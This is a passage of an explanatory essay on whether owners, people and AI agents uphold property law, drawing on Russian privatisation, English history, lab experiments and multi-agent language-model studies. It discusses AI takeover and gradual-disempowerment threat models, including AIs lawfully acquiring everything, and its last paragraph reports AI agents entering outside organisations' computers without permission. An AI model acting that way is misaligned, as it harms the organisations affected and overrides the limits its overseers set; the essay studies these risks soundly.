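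His conditions could also fail without an explosion. Filan asked about one AI that slowly pulled ahead of the others, and about twenty that shot ahead together. Assadi thought both were worse than gradual progress by many AIs, but less bad than a single AI that advanced very fast. He put the overall risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if governments gave AIs property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

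He also expects the rights to give companies a reason to build AIs with better goals, since a company could recover its training costs only from an AI that wanted to share its wages. Filan objected that a company with that much control over an AI's goals would hardly need property rights to keep people safe. Assadi agreed that the rights would have little point if such control lasted forever, but he expects the values of later AIs to drift. His plan therefore works only if the AIs acquire enough property to care about precedent before their values drift too far and before they are strong enough to take what they want. If AIs automate research faster, legislatures and courts will have less time to give them that property.

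## Do agents who gain from the rule of law work to keep it?

If people and AIs came to own property under the same courts, somebody would still have to vote for those courts, pay for them and stop the powerful from misusing them. Owners have the most to lose when property becomes insecure, so we might expect them to do this work. Russia in the 1990s was a large-scale test of that expectation.

By July 1994, the Russian government had turned 14,000 medium and large state enterprises, about 70% of industry, into joint-stock companies. Workers and outsiders held scattered stakes, so managers usually controlled the companies. In 1995–97, the government transferred some of its most valuable remaining firms to a few bankers and industrialists, who became known as oligarchs, in exchange for help re-electing President Yeltsin. Hoff and Stiglitz quote Anatoly Chubais, the main architect of the privatisation,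 complaining that Russia's businessmen were "stealing absolutely everything". He was willing to let them because he expected them to become decent administrators once they owned the property. Many Western economists also expected the new owners to lobby for courts and enforceable contracts, but instead $15–20 billion a year, about 5% of national output, left the country between 1995 and 2001.

### Why an owner might not want law

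Hoff and Stiglitz model owners who can either build up their firms or strip them of their assets. An owner who builds needs customers and suppliers to keep their contracts, so she supports the rule of law. An owner who strips takes the money and leaves, so she has little use for the law, and it might stop her. As more owners strip, the rule of law becomes less likely to be established, which makes building less attractive to everyone else.

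In their numerical example, with payoffs converted into coins, building is worth 100 coins under the rule of law and 25 without it. Stripping is worth between 0 and 100 coins, depending on the owner's talent for it, and owners are spread evenly over that range. If a share *x* of them strip, the rule of law arises with probability (1 − *x*)². Building is then worth, on average,

25 + 75 × (1 − *x*)²,

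and every owner who could get more than this by stripping will strip.

| Owners expected to strip | Chance of the rule of law | Average value of building | Owners who then strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100 | 0% |
| 10% | 81% | 86 | 14% |
| 30% | 49% | 62 | 38% |
| 50% | 25% | 44 | 56% |
| 67% | 11% | 33 | 67% |
| 90% | 1% | 26 | 74% |

Expectations match behaviour when no owners strip and when two thirds do, but the equilibrium at zero is unstable. If owners expect even a few others to strip, slightly more than that will do so, and the share grows until it reaches two thirds. The rule of law then has a 1 in 9 chance of being established. Owners average about 56 coins each, although each could have had 100 by building under the rule of law, and even the most talented stripper can get no more than 100 without it.

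In this example, Hoff and Stiglitz assume that the rule of law would not reduce what asset strippers can take, so the strippers neither gain nor lose from it. Their indifference is enough to keep support for it low, even if they don't oppose it.

Suppose instead that the rule of law would halve what an owner could strip. There are then two stable equilibria: one in which everybody builds and the rule of law is certain to be established, and one in which about 59% strip and it has a 17% chance. Owners end up in the first if they expect fewer than half of the others to strip, so their past experience matters a great deal. Hoff and Stiglitz think that Russians had good reason to be pessimistic after a corrupt privatisation and decades of illegal dealing alongside the official economy. In Poland, people could organise and hold the state to account through the Catholic Church and the Solidarity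 trade union.

An owner who plans ahead could in principle strip her firm and still vote for the rule of law to protect the proceeds, but Hoff and Stiglitz give two reasons why she might not: she has less left in the firm to protect, and a court that people regarded as fair might refuse to protect what she had taken. Some Russians also wanted to delay the rule of law until they had acquired more state property. And once capital could move freely, an owner could send her money to a country whose courts already worked. She then benefited from the rule of law abroad and from its absence at home, so she had little reason to improve Russian courts, however far ahead she planned.

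Hoff and Stiglitz also consider people who support law whether or not they gain from it. In the original example, suppose a tenth of owners always build and always support law. The share of owners who support law then rises from 33% to 48%, because their building makes it safer for others to build. If a fifth always support law, the total reaches 67%, and if a third do, all owners support it. This fits Steven Byrnes's view that peaceful societies rely on people who care about norms for their own sake. It counts against the claim that self-interest is enough, since the self-interested owners in the example support law in large numbers only when others support it unconditionally.

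### What Russian firms wanted

In 1999, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development asked firms in post-communist countries whether they were confident that the legal system would uphold their contract and property rights in business disputes. 73% of firms in Russia said they were not, compared with 25% in Poland and 23% in Estonia.

Hoff and Stiglitz suspected that natural resources were partly to blame, because an oil well is easier to strip than a factory. In the three countries where fuel and minerals made up more than a fifth of exports, an average of 68% of firms lacked confidence, compared with 40% in the six countries where they made up less than a tenth. But in Moldova, which exported hardly any fuel or minerals, 74% of firms lacked confidence. Hoff and Stiglitz accept that 14 countries are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and that poor courts may themselves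 hold back manufacturing and leave a country dependent on raw materials.

The survey also measured trust in the courts, which is different from wanting better ones. A manager who expects to lose a case because her rival has bribed the judge may want honest judges more than anyone.

Later research suggests that many Russian firms did want law, at least for some purposes. Timothy Frye surveyed 500 company managers in 2000 and found that they trusted the courts much more in disputes with other private firms than in disputes with the state. Jordan Gans-Morse found that firms later relied less on criminal protection and more on lawyers and courts. Stanislav Markus studied firms in Russia and Ukraine and concluded that threats to firms often came from low-level officials whom the central government didn't control. Firms defended themselves by forming alliances with workers, local residents and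 foreign partners.

This makes the original pessimism look overdone, but it doesn't show that Chubais was right. A firm may sue a late-paying customer without spending anything to make courts independent of the governor. The alliances Markus describes protected the firms that formed them but could leave other firms as exposed as before.

### When the rich prefer weak protection

The owners in Hoff and Stiglitz's model are all too small to buy special treatment. Sonin (2002), in *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights*, considers owners who can. Where the state protects property badly, people pay for private protection, such as guards, lawyers or a friendly official. These guards and officials can also help an owner take from others, and a rich owner can afford more of them.

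Suppose one rich owner has 40 coins and sixty small owners have 1 coin each. Each owner divides her money between spending now, investing and private protection, and invested money doubles. If the state protects property fully, nobody buys private protection. In a version of Sonin's model where the state protects property only partly, each owner spends a fifth of her money on protection, and the rich owner gains some of the others' capital because she spends more.

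| | Full public protection | Partial public protection |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on private protection by all owners | 0 | 20 |
| Rich owner spends now | 20 | 16 |
| Rich owner receives later | 40 | 65 |
| Each small owner spends now | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Each small owner receives later | 1 | 0.26 |

Under partial protection, total later income falls from 100 coins to 80, but the rich owner gains 25. She is better off overall, so she would oppose a reform that made property secure. Her preference depends on how unequal the owners are. If she had 40 coins and faced six owners with 10 each, she would prefer full protection, because taking from them would bring in less than it cost her.

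More patience doesn't solve this problem. Sonin's equations seem to imply that an influential owner who values the future more will prefer weaker public protection, although he states the opposite. In this example, the rich owner's gains all come later, so giving more weight to later income makes her prefer slightly weaker protection.

Russia's oligarchs behaved much as the model predicts while their influence lasted. According to Sonin, they blocked the government's attempts to make property more secure. During a 1997 struggle over the telecommunications company Svyazinvest, one of the groups announced that it was fighting for the rule of law. Sonin quotes Stiglitz's remark that oligarchs demanded law only as their special influence on Russia's rulers faded. This gives Barnett's argument about obsolescence some support, because agents who expect to lose their advantages have a reason to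 want courts. But they may recognize that reason only after they have lost the power to create courts.

Turnover among the powerful could bring that moment forward. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) argue that rotating the ruling elite can improve property protection under some conditions. They also point out that a ruler's own stake in the economy does little to protect other owners if the courts exempt him and his friends from the rules. Olson's ruler, with his encompassing interest, can likewise protect the firms he owns and rob the rest.

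### How wealth can subvert a court

Courts in an unequal society can stay open and still fail to protect weak owners. *The injustice of inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2003) models a dispute in which one person takes another's investment and the victim decides whether to sue. Both can bribe the judge, and both can punish a judge who takes their money and rules against them. The judge also gets some satisfaction from following the law. The victim wins only if that satisfaction is greater than the difference between the thief's power to punish the judge and the victim's own.

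Suppose the judge's respect for the law is worth 3 and a shopkeeper's power is 2. The shopkeeper would win against a thief with a power of 4, because the gap between their powers is 2, which is less than 3. She would lose against a thief with a power of 10, because the gap is 8. If everyone knows these numbers in advance, the weaker thief doesn't steal, and the stronger one steals without being sued. The court hears no cases either way, so a lack of cases could mean that property is safe or that victims have given up.

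The shopkeeper will then invest less, like the farmer whose orchard might be seized. Glaeser and colleagues add that the powerful may take over the projects she gives up. If large firms can run these projects almost as well, total output hardly falls and the powerful lose little by leaving her unprotected.

One of the three economists, Andrei Shleifer, had been among those who expected Russia's new owners to lobby for good institutions. He and his co-authors compared Russia with the United States after 1865, when railway and other transport companies bribed officials for public land, sometimes on 999-year leases for a dollar. American voters eventually elected reformers who regulated the companies and broke up some of the largest. The United States therefore recovered fairly peacefully, but the pressure for reform came mainly from people the existing arrangement had hurt, whose votes the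 rich couldn't ignore.

Russian voters also turned against the oligarchs. Glaeser and colleagues describe how Vladimir Putin won office by promising law and order, then confiscated some oligarchs' assets and forced them to emigrate. Voters' anger at wealth gained outside the law had strengthened a ruler who wasn't subject to the courts himself.

### Taking property without breaking the law

Putin's government soon used legal procedures to take major assets. It presented the oil company Yukos with enormous bills for back taxes and auctioned its main production business in 2004 to collect them. Yukos was bankrupt by 2006. Hoff and Stiglitz had already noted that powerful groups in Russia abused bankruptcy law to acquire other people's firms. A rival might buy one of a firm's small overdue debts, ask a court to declare the firm insolvent and arrange for a friendly administrator to run it.

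Company law offers similar opportunities. If an investor owns 20 of a firm's 100 shares and the managers issue 900 new ones to their friends, her stake falls from 20% to 2%. Sonin describes an oil company whose managers sold its property and licences to new firms while a new shareholder spent two years in court trying to gain control. He eventually won control, but then had to fight over what the managers had sold.

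Even if a court called these cases abuses, rules that apply equally to everyone could still dispossess some people. Suppose Hanson's retiree has 1,000 coins, earns 5% a year on them and spends 30 coins a year on food and rent. A new 4% tax on wealth would take less than she earns, but she would run out of money after about 41 years. An AI that earned 20% on its wealth would pay the same rate and keep getting richer. The AI may therefore never fear that its own property will be taken next, and that fear is supposed to protect the retiree.

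This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on AIs respecting property. An AI can follow every rule and still end up with everything, by voting for such a tax, drafting laws that suit it, or persuading people to sign contracts they don't understand. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon outperform people at nearly all work, and people become a minority of both consumers and voters without anyone having to steal anything.

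According to the argument from obsolescence, an AI that expects its own returns to fall might oppose a tax that ruins owners with low incomes. But this would help the retiree only if enough influential AIs expected to need the same protection soon.

People could also keep political power for themselves. *How to Count AIs* argues that they could still vote, regulate AIs and tax the companies that hold the AIs' property. Taxes might also cause a smaller drop in work among AIs than among people, because an AI may have no use for leisure. The revenue could support people who lost their jobs. This is a good reason to let AIs own property without letting them vote, but AIs could still influence elections and write most of the laws that politicians pass.

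A constitution could give people a veto over any law that affected their property. But Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin show in *Political Economy of Redistribution* that giving more players a veto can make property less secure overall. Players without a veto may defend one another because each could be the next victim, and a player who receives a veto no longer needs the others. A veto for people could therefore protect them, while giving one to another group might deprive them of an ally.

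### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI trying to seize it. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and markets need them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, governments live largely on citizens' taxes, and even a dictator needs people to staff his police. If AIs did all this work, governments and firms would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

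The second kind of influence could fade if governments came to rely less on their citizens' taxes. Suppose a government breaks a promise to its citizens, who respond by producing half as much. The government loses 40% of its revenue if they supply 80% of it, but only 2.5%, which it may hardly notice, if they supply 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil and can neglect their citizens. Automating the police would also remove officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

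If AIs drafted and interpreted the law, it could become hard for people to use. A person might need an AI to tell her what her rights were. She would still legally own her property, but she would have lost some of the broad access to the law that the rule of law requires. AIs could also lawfully outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford food. That danger would be greatest for people who live on wages or savings, because those who already owned land or power stations would get richer as prices rose.

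Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) thinks scenarios of this kind leave out too much of what people do. He objects that the feedback in them only makes matters worse. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, which could slow the spread of AI or change its direction. He expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

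The reforms that followed the American railway scandals partly support Jedlička. But the reformers lived in an economy that needed their labour, and they could threaten politicians with defeat. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that firms would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that automated surveillance could stop protests early. Both sides could be right at different times, with resistance most effective while people still do much of the work. A major conflict might not save the rule of law either, because the winners might confiscate a great deal of property.

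### England after 1688

England is the standard example of owners who did secure legal limits on their ruler. Its Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money, sold monopolies and, in 1672, suspended payments on royal debts. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, Parliament met every year and controlled taxation. A 1701 law also stopped the monarch from dismissing judges at will.

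Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that these changes made the government's promises believable, and used its borrowing as evidence. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% interest on some loans in the early 1690s and about 3% in the 1730s. Lenders would hardly have lent so much, at falling rates, to a government they expected to default.

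Later work has weakened the case that the Revolution of 1688 protected property and made government borrowing easier. Gregory Clark looked at private returns on land and other assets from 1540 to 1800 and found no sign that the Revolution made property safer, perhaps because it was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that interest rates on government debt stayed high and volatile for about four decades afterward, partly because of wars. David Stasavage argued that lenders' confidence depended on whether the Whigs, the party many of them belonged to, held power. Parliament probably did make it easier for the government to borrow, but this took decades and depended a lot on the lenders' political strength.

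Even so, English owners did far more to limit their government than Russian owners did, probably for several reasons. They already had a Parliament where they could act together and courts they were used to using. Most of them held their land under titles that an honest judge would uphold, whereas an oligarch who got his shares in a rigged auction had reason to fear an honest judge. The English government was also fighting an expensive war with France and needed the owners' money.

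Movable wealth seems to have helped the rule of law in England and harmed it in Russia. Huang (2022) argues that commercial and industrial wealth encourages secure property because it is widely spread and easier than land to move or hide. Ordinary people are much less likely to be protected in an economy based on natural resources. English lenders could withhold their money until the government offered better terms. Russian owners could send theirs abroad, so they had little reason to bargain for better courts at home. Owners who can leave have influence over a government that needs them to stay, but they may also have less reason to reform it.

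English property owners secured protection mainly for themselves. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Parliament passed thousands of acts that enclosed common land, and many villagers who had grazed animals there by custom got little or nothing in return. Few of these villagers could vote, but the landowners were well represented in Parliament and so could enclose the commons without breaking the law. In a model that Huang (2024) compares with England's history, ordinary people's property becomes much more secure only after they gain political rights.

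## Do property rules emerge in experiments with people and artificial agents?

Researchers can start many small societies in a laboratory under identical rules and count how many come to respect property. England's settlement of 1688 and Russia's privatisation each happened only once, so nobody can tell how often owners in the same position would have ended up with working courts.

### Villages with no police

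Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, put people into a computerised village where they could produce, trade and steal. Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, describes the design. Each of eight villagers had a house and a field that produced red and blue items. At the end of each period, villagers earned cash for the items in their own houses. Half became more efficient as they made more red items, and the other half as they made more blue items. Villagers who kept to themselves could earn 26 or 30 cents a period, while a pair who specialised and traded could earn 80 and 90 cents. About two thirds of what a village could earn therefore depended on trade.

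Any villager could drag items out of anyone else's field or house without penalty. The instructions didn't mention this, so people had to discover it. The screen recorded every such move in red, and villagers could discuss it in a chat room, though they weren't allowed to make threats. During each 67-minute session, villagers started in pairs, then merged into groups of four and finally into one group of eight.

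Some groups established property without any enforcement and prospered, while others, Wilson reports, failed spectacularly. Kimbrough and colleagues found that property emerged where people organised themselves into groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit from avoiding theft, and then behaved accordingly. A coordination game with several equilibria should produce this kind of variation between groups. Groups facing the same rules had the same incentives, so incentives can't explain why one village traded and another plundered.

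In further versions, Kimbrough and colleagues gave villagers optional ways to protect their own goods. These options tended to make outcomes worse on average. Private protection is therefore a doubtful substitute for a shared rule, even when people can choose whether to use it.

A period of unenforced property can also have lasting effects. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson studied three separate villages that could get one good only through long-distance trade. People with a history of unenforced property were worse at forming the relationships this trade required. This resembles the pessimism that Hoff and Stiglitz describe among Russian owners.

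People can stop taking from one another, at least when they need each other. *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which subjects had good and bad periods at different times from one another. Many began by trying to take from others, who could resist at a cost to both sides. Over time they shifted to giving in good periods and receiving in bad ones, though the instructions never suggested it. Each subject benefited from having a neighbour who could return the favour, which someone with nothing to offer could not do.

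### Self-interest or resentment?

The villagers presumably had different plans for their money, and they could agree to stop stealing without knowing each other's plans. To that extent, the successful villages support the idea that agents with different goals can share an interest in property. But the villagers also had a human sense of right and wrong, and Wilson thinks this explains much of their success.

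Wilson points to the 175,143 words that 480 people typed across 60 sessions of four experiments. Forms of "steal" appeared 397 times, about 50 times as often as in ordinary American English, though the instructions had described only the movement of items on a screen. He argues that people resent losing what they already have, sympathise with others who lose things, and so feel bound by a rule against taking.

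A related experiment gives this some support. People could resell a good that somebody else had produced, but the producer still had it afterwards. In 5,183 words of chat, they never used any form of "steal", compared with about 12 uses expected at the rate in the other experiments. Producers may well lose sales when others can resell their goods, so they would have had a purely financial reason to complain.

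Villagers also often reasoned about profit in the chats. One told a thief that teamwork would be more profitable in the long run. Kimbrough and colleagues likewise list understanding the gains from trade among the things that made property emerge. Both motives were probably at work, but these experiments can't separate their effects because every villager had both.

In one session, three participants offered one holdout, a persistent thief, whatever he needed if he would stop. They told him that he wasn't making any money, and he answered that it was just a game. Asked why he had moved one person's goods to somebody else, he said "just because". Offering him profitable trade didn't work because he didn't care much about profit. Most holdouts ignored the others' pleas, and Wilson noticed that they tended to avert their eyes when collecting their earnings. That suggests they felt shame, which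 an artificial agent might not feel.

Other groups punished a thief without abandoning their own rule. In an experiment modelled on whaling, participants caught circles, worth up to 100 cents each, that drifted across a screen. If two people caught the same circle, each got a quarter of its value and the remaining half was lost. When one participant boasted of taking circles that others had already hit, the rest agreed to steal only from him, and they kept to the agreement. This resembles Hadfield and Weingast's boycott, except that the punishers also made money.

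The same experiment tested whether people would find the most suitable rule. Under the rule North Atlantic whalers had used for slow whales, a whale belonged to a ship only while the ship's line held it. For fiercer whales, American crews let the first ship to plant a marked harpoon keep its claim even if the line came loose. Participants who settled on a rule readily adopted the first one for slow circles, but the second did not reliably appear when the circles became faster and harder to catch, even though people could buy coloured lines to mark their claims. Under Demsetz's theory, we would expect new property rules to emerge when they become worth having, but participants often failed to adopt the one whalers had found useful.

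Respect for property can also depend on how the owner came by it. *Thou shalt not steal* (Faillo 2018) reports that without social enforcement, people took a lot from others, though less than the maximum that self-interest would predict. They respected property more when its owner had worked for it. Such respect would be a poor basis for the security of Hanson's retiree.

Formal law may change what people are willing to take. A programme in rural Benin introduced formal land rights in randomly chosen places. Ten years later, Fabbri (2024) gave people there the chance to take money from strangers, and found that formal rights had increased respect for strangers' property regardless of enforcement. Because the programme was randomised, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of countries. The result fits Byrnes's view that people come to care about norms for their own sake, but it is little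 evidence of what an agent without that tendency would do.

### Paying for everyone's protection

The rule of law also depends on people paying for protection that benefits others. In *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, Bruner and Boyce (2013) tested whether people would do this in groups of two or four. In each round, everyone had $10 to divide among production, conflict and shared security. Money spent on conflict protected the spender's own output and captured some of the others'. Money spent on shared security made everyone's output harder to capture, even for the person who paid for it.

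If people choose all three amounts at once, conflict is always the better purchase, so a self-interested person spends nothing on security. The result changes if everyone pays for security first and sees the total before deciding how much to fight. Better security makes fighting less effective, so the others will fight less. The model then predicts these amounts per person, provided production is profitable enough:

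| Group and order of choices | Shared security | Conflict | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, all at once | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Two people, security first | $3.33 | $0 | $6.67 |
| Four people, all at once | $0 | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| Four people, security first | $2.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

The subjects behaved roughly as the model predicts. When they made all their choices at once, their average contribution to security was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they chose their security contributions first, they contributed some, fought less and produced more. They still contributed less than predicted, and contributions fell over time. Larger groups contributed about as much per person as small ones, but fought more and produced less.

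Bruner and Boyce reshuffled the groups after every round and kept everyone anonymous, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. People still paid for a public good that also protected strangers, which is encouraging for the claim that agents with different goals all have reason to uphold the rule of law. But each payer was protected too and could reduce the fighting she would face, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pay to protect someone whose losses don't affect them.

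How people treat property in experiments also varies with the society they come from. Campos-Ortiz, Putterman and their co-authors ran an experiment on theft with 555 people in five countries, in groups of five. Subjects stole more than was best for the group as a whole. Those from countries with more trust or a greater sense of safety were more likely to refrain from theft at first and to put more into production. Those from countries with better political institutions were more willing to protect property through compulsory taxes. All the subjects played by the same rules, so the rules can't easily explain these differences, but five countries are too few to identify which feature of a society matters.

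### Contests between unequal sides

The villagers could all steal equally well, but *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested Hirshleifer's model of production and conflict with sides that could start out unequal. The model predicts a "paradox of power", in which a poorer side often gains on a richer one because it has more reason to fight.

The earlier contest over a common pot shows how this happens. Suppose one agent starts with 140 units of resources and the other with 60, instead of 100 each. Each still does best by spending 50 on arms, because a unit of arms captures as much of the pot for one as for the other. They produce 100 units with the rest, and each takes 50. Compared with secure property, the richer agent loses 90 units and the poorer one loses 10. If they start with 160 and 40, the poorer agent spends everything on arms and takes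 about 49 units, which is more than the 40 it would have if property were secure.

Durham and colleagues ran 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox. Behaviour was much closer to the self-interested equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome that would have earned the group the most. It moved somewhat towards cooperation when people kept the same partners, and by the sixteenth round. This would be expected if people were slowly learning to trust each other, but most were still putting a lot into conflict.

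An agent with few possessions may therefore gain from insecurity even if it is no better at fighting than anyone else. That gives some support to Assadi's proposal to let AIs acquire property, since an AI that owns more has less to gain from a contest. But in *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008), the richer side gains relative to the poorer one once conflict is decisive enough, so people couldn't count on the paradox to protect them from a much stronger AI.

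Unequal strength also affects whether two sides can make a deal. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that conflict was more likely between unequal sides when they made their own demands. When an outside mediator made the proposal, the balance of power had no effect on how often they fought. An agreed starting point seems to prevent some of the conflict that comes from each side guessing what the other will accept. A court could provide one, as long as the stronger side found its proposals acceptable.

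### Programs that learn the rules

*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010) compared people with simple artificial agents in a similar village. The agents returned favours and kept changes that increased their earnings. Kimbrough adjusted them until they behaved as people did when property was protected, then used them to predict what people would do when theft was possible. The predictions failed because in five of the six sessions people invented a rule that the agents didn't have.

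Under this rule, which Kimbrough calls "mutual taking", villagers could trade by taking things from one another. One group agreed that anything in a field was free to take and that nobody would touch what was in a house. A villager could then offer goods by putting them in her field. When Kimbrough made the rule available to the agents, they adopted it and again behaved like people. Agents that only pursue earnings and return favours can therefore follow a property rule once somebody gives them one. Their failure to find the rule on their own is weaker evidence, because they were very simple and could do only what their programmer allowed.

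Later agents learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever had brought them rewards. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) placed such agents in a world with berries, some of which poisoned them after a delay. An agent that ate a forbidden berry became marked, and others earned a reward for punishing it. The agents learned to enforce and obey the ban on poisonous berries better when a second rule banned a harmless berry, because the extra rule gave them more practice at punishing.

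This illustrates why an agent might enforce rules it has no other use for. But the researchers wrote the list of forbidden berries and rewarded the agents that punished violators. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, agents enforce the rules because they expect the rules to protect them, which these agents didn't have to work out. These agents also all wanted the same thing and had no savings that lawlessness would put at risk.

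Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell's *Get It in Writing* (2022) let learning agents make contracts with one another. An agent could propose a contract to transfer reward between agents depending on how they behaved, and the others could refuse it. With a wide enough choice of contracts and full information, agents that pursue only their own rewards reach the highest total reward in equilibrium. Because the software enforced every contract, the result shows how much self-interested agents could gain from a reliable court, but not whether they would build or obey one.

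### Societies of language models

Language models let artificial agents make much more varied choices, including what rules to propose. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test, GovSim, in which five agents fished a shared lake. The lake held up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left after each month's fishing doubled, up to that limit. The agents could safely take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, but the stock collapsed if it fell below 5 tonnes. The best of the 15 models tested avoided collapse for a year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did.

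Those models are now well out of date, so the low survival rate is weak evidence of how current ones would do. The design would also be limited with better models, because the fish belonged to nobody until an agent caught them and every agent wanted more fish.

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the question of property, because its agents had land and food and could farm, trade or rob one another. Robbery was widespread at first. Defeated agents then submitted to stronger ones until a single ruler had authority over everybody, and the society became peaceful. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes told the same story in *Leviathan*, and the training data of language models certainly includes that book and centuries of commentary on it. The agents may therefore have been repeating a familiar story rather than reasoning their way to a ruler.

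Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) suggests that imitation can matter a great deal. They gave models points that they could keep or put into a common fund, which would be multiplied and divided equally. In a single round, an agent that cares only about its own points should keep them. GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, shared 96% of the time. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, shared 20% of the time. GPT-4o's generosity can't have come from a calculation of self-interest, so it provides little evidence about what Barnett's argument predicts. The o1 result is closer to what the argument assumes about agents.

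Even repeated dealings and penalties don't always make such models cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues let models choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Some older models sustained high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models in the o1 family struggled to do so. The models that struggled may have missed a chance to gain, so reasoning about self-interest doesn't reliably lead a model to the lawful outcome, even when sanctions could support it.

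Models also differ in how much the prospect of future rounds affects their cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied the chance that a game would end. Google's Gemini models cooperated much less when the game was likely to end soon, in line with the theory, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and other players exploited them. The models faced the same payoffs, so a prediction about "rational agents" would have held for Google's models but not for OpenAI's.

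Artificial agents can form conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), pairs of language models earned points for choosing the same name for something. Each model saw only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on a single name. A committed minority could then push the population to a different one. A property rule could be harder to overturn, because agents may lose property when the rule changes but lose nothing when a name changes. Still, the result suggests that a convention won't necessarily last just because everyone currently follows it.

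A closer test of the shared interest in law would give agents unrelated goals and property that they could keep or lose over a long period. Some owners would have to be too weak to retaliate and have nothing to sell. Researchers would also need to disguise the test so that a model couldn't act out a known experiment, and repeat it after training had weakened the model's habit of cooperating. If the stronger agents still left the weak owners alone, but began stealing from them when theft no longer endangered their own property, that would be good evidence for Barnett and Assadi's mechanism.

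Artificial agents don't automatically respect other people's systems. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered outside organisations' computers without permission. These agents owned nothing they could lose and had no long-term stake in dealing with their victims, so we can't tell from the break-ins how an agent with property to protect would behave.
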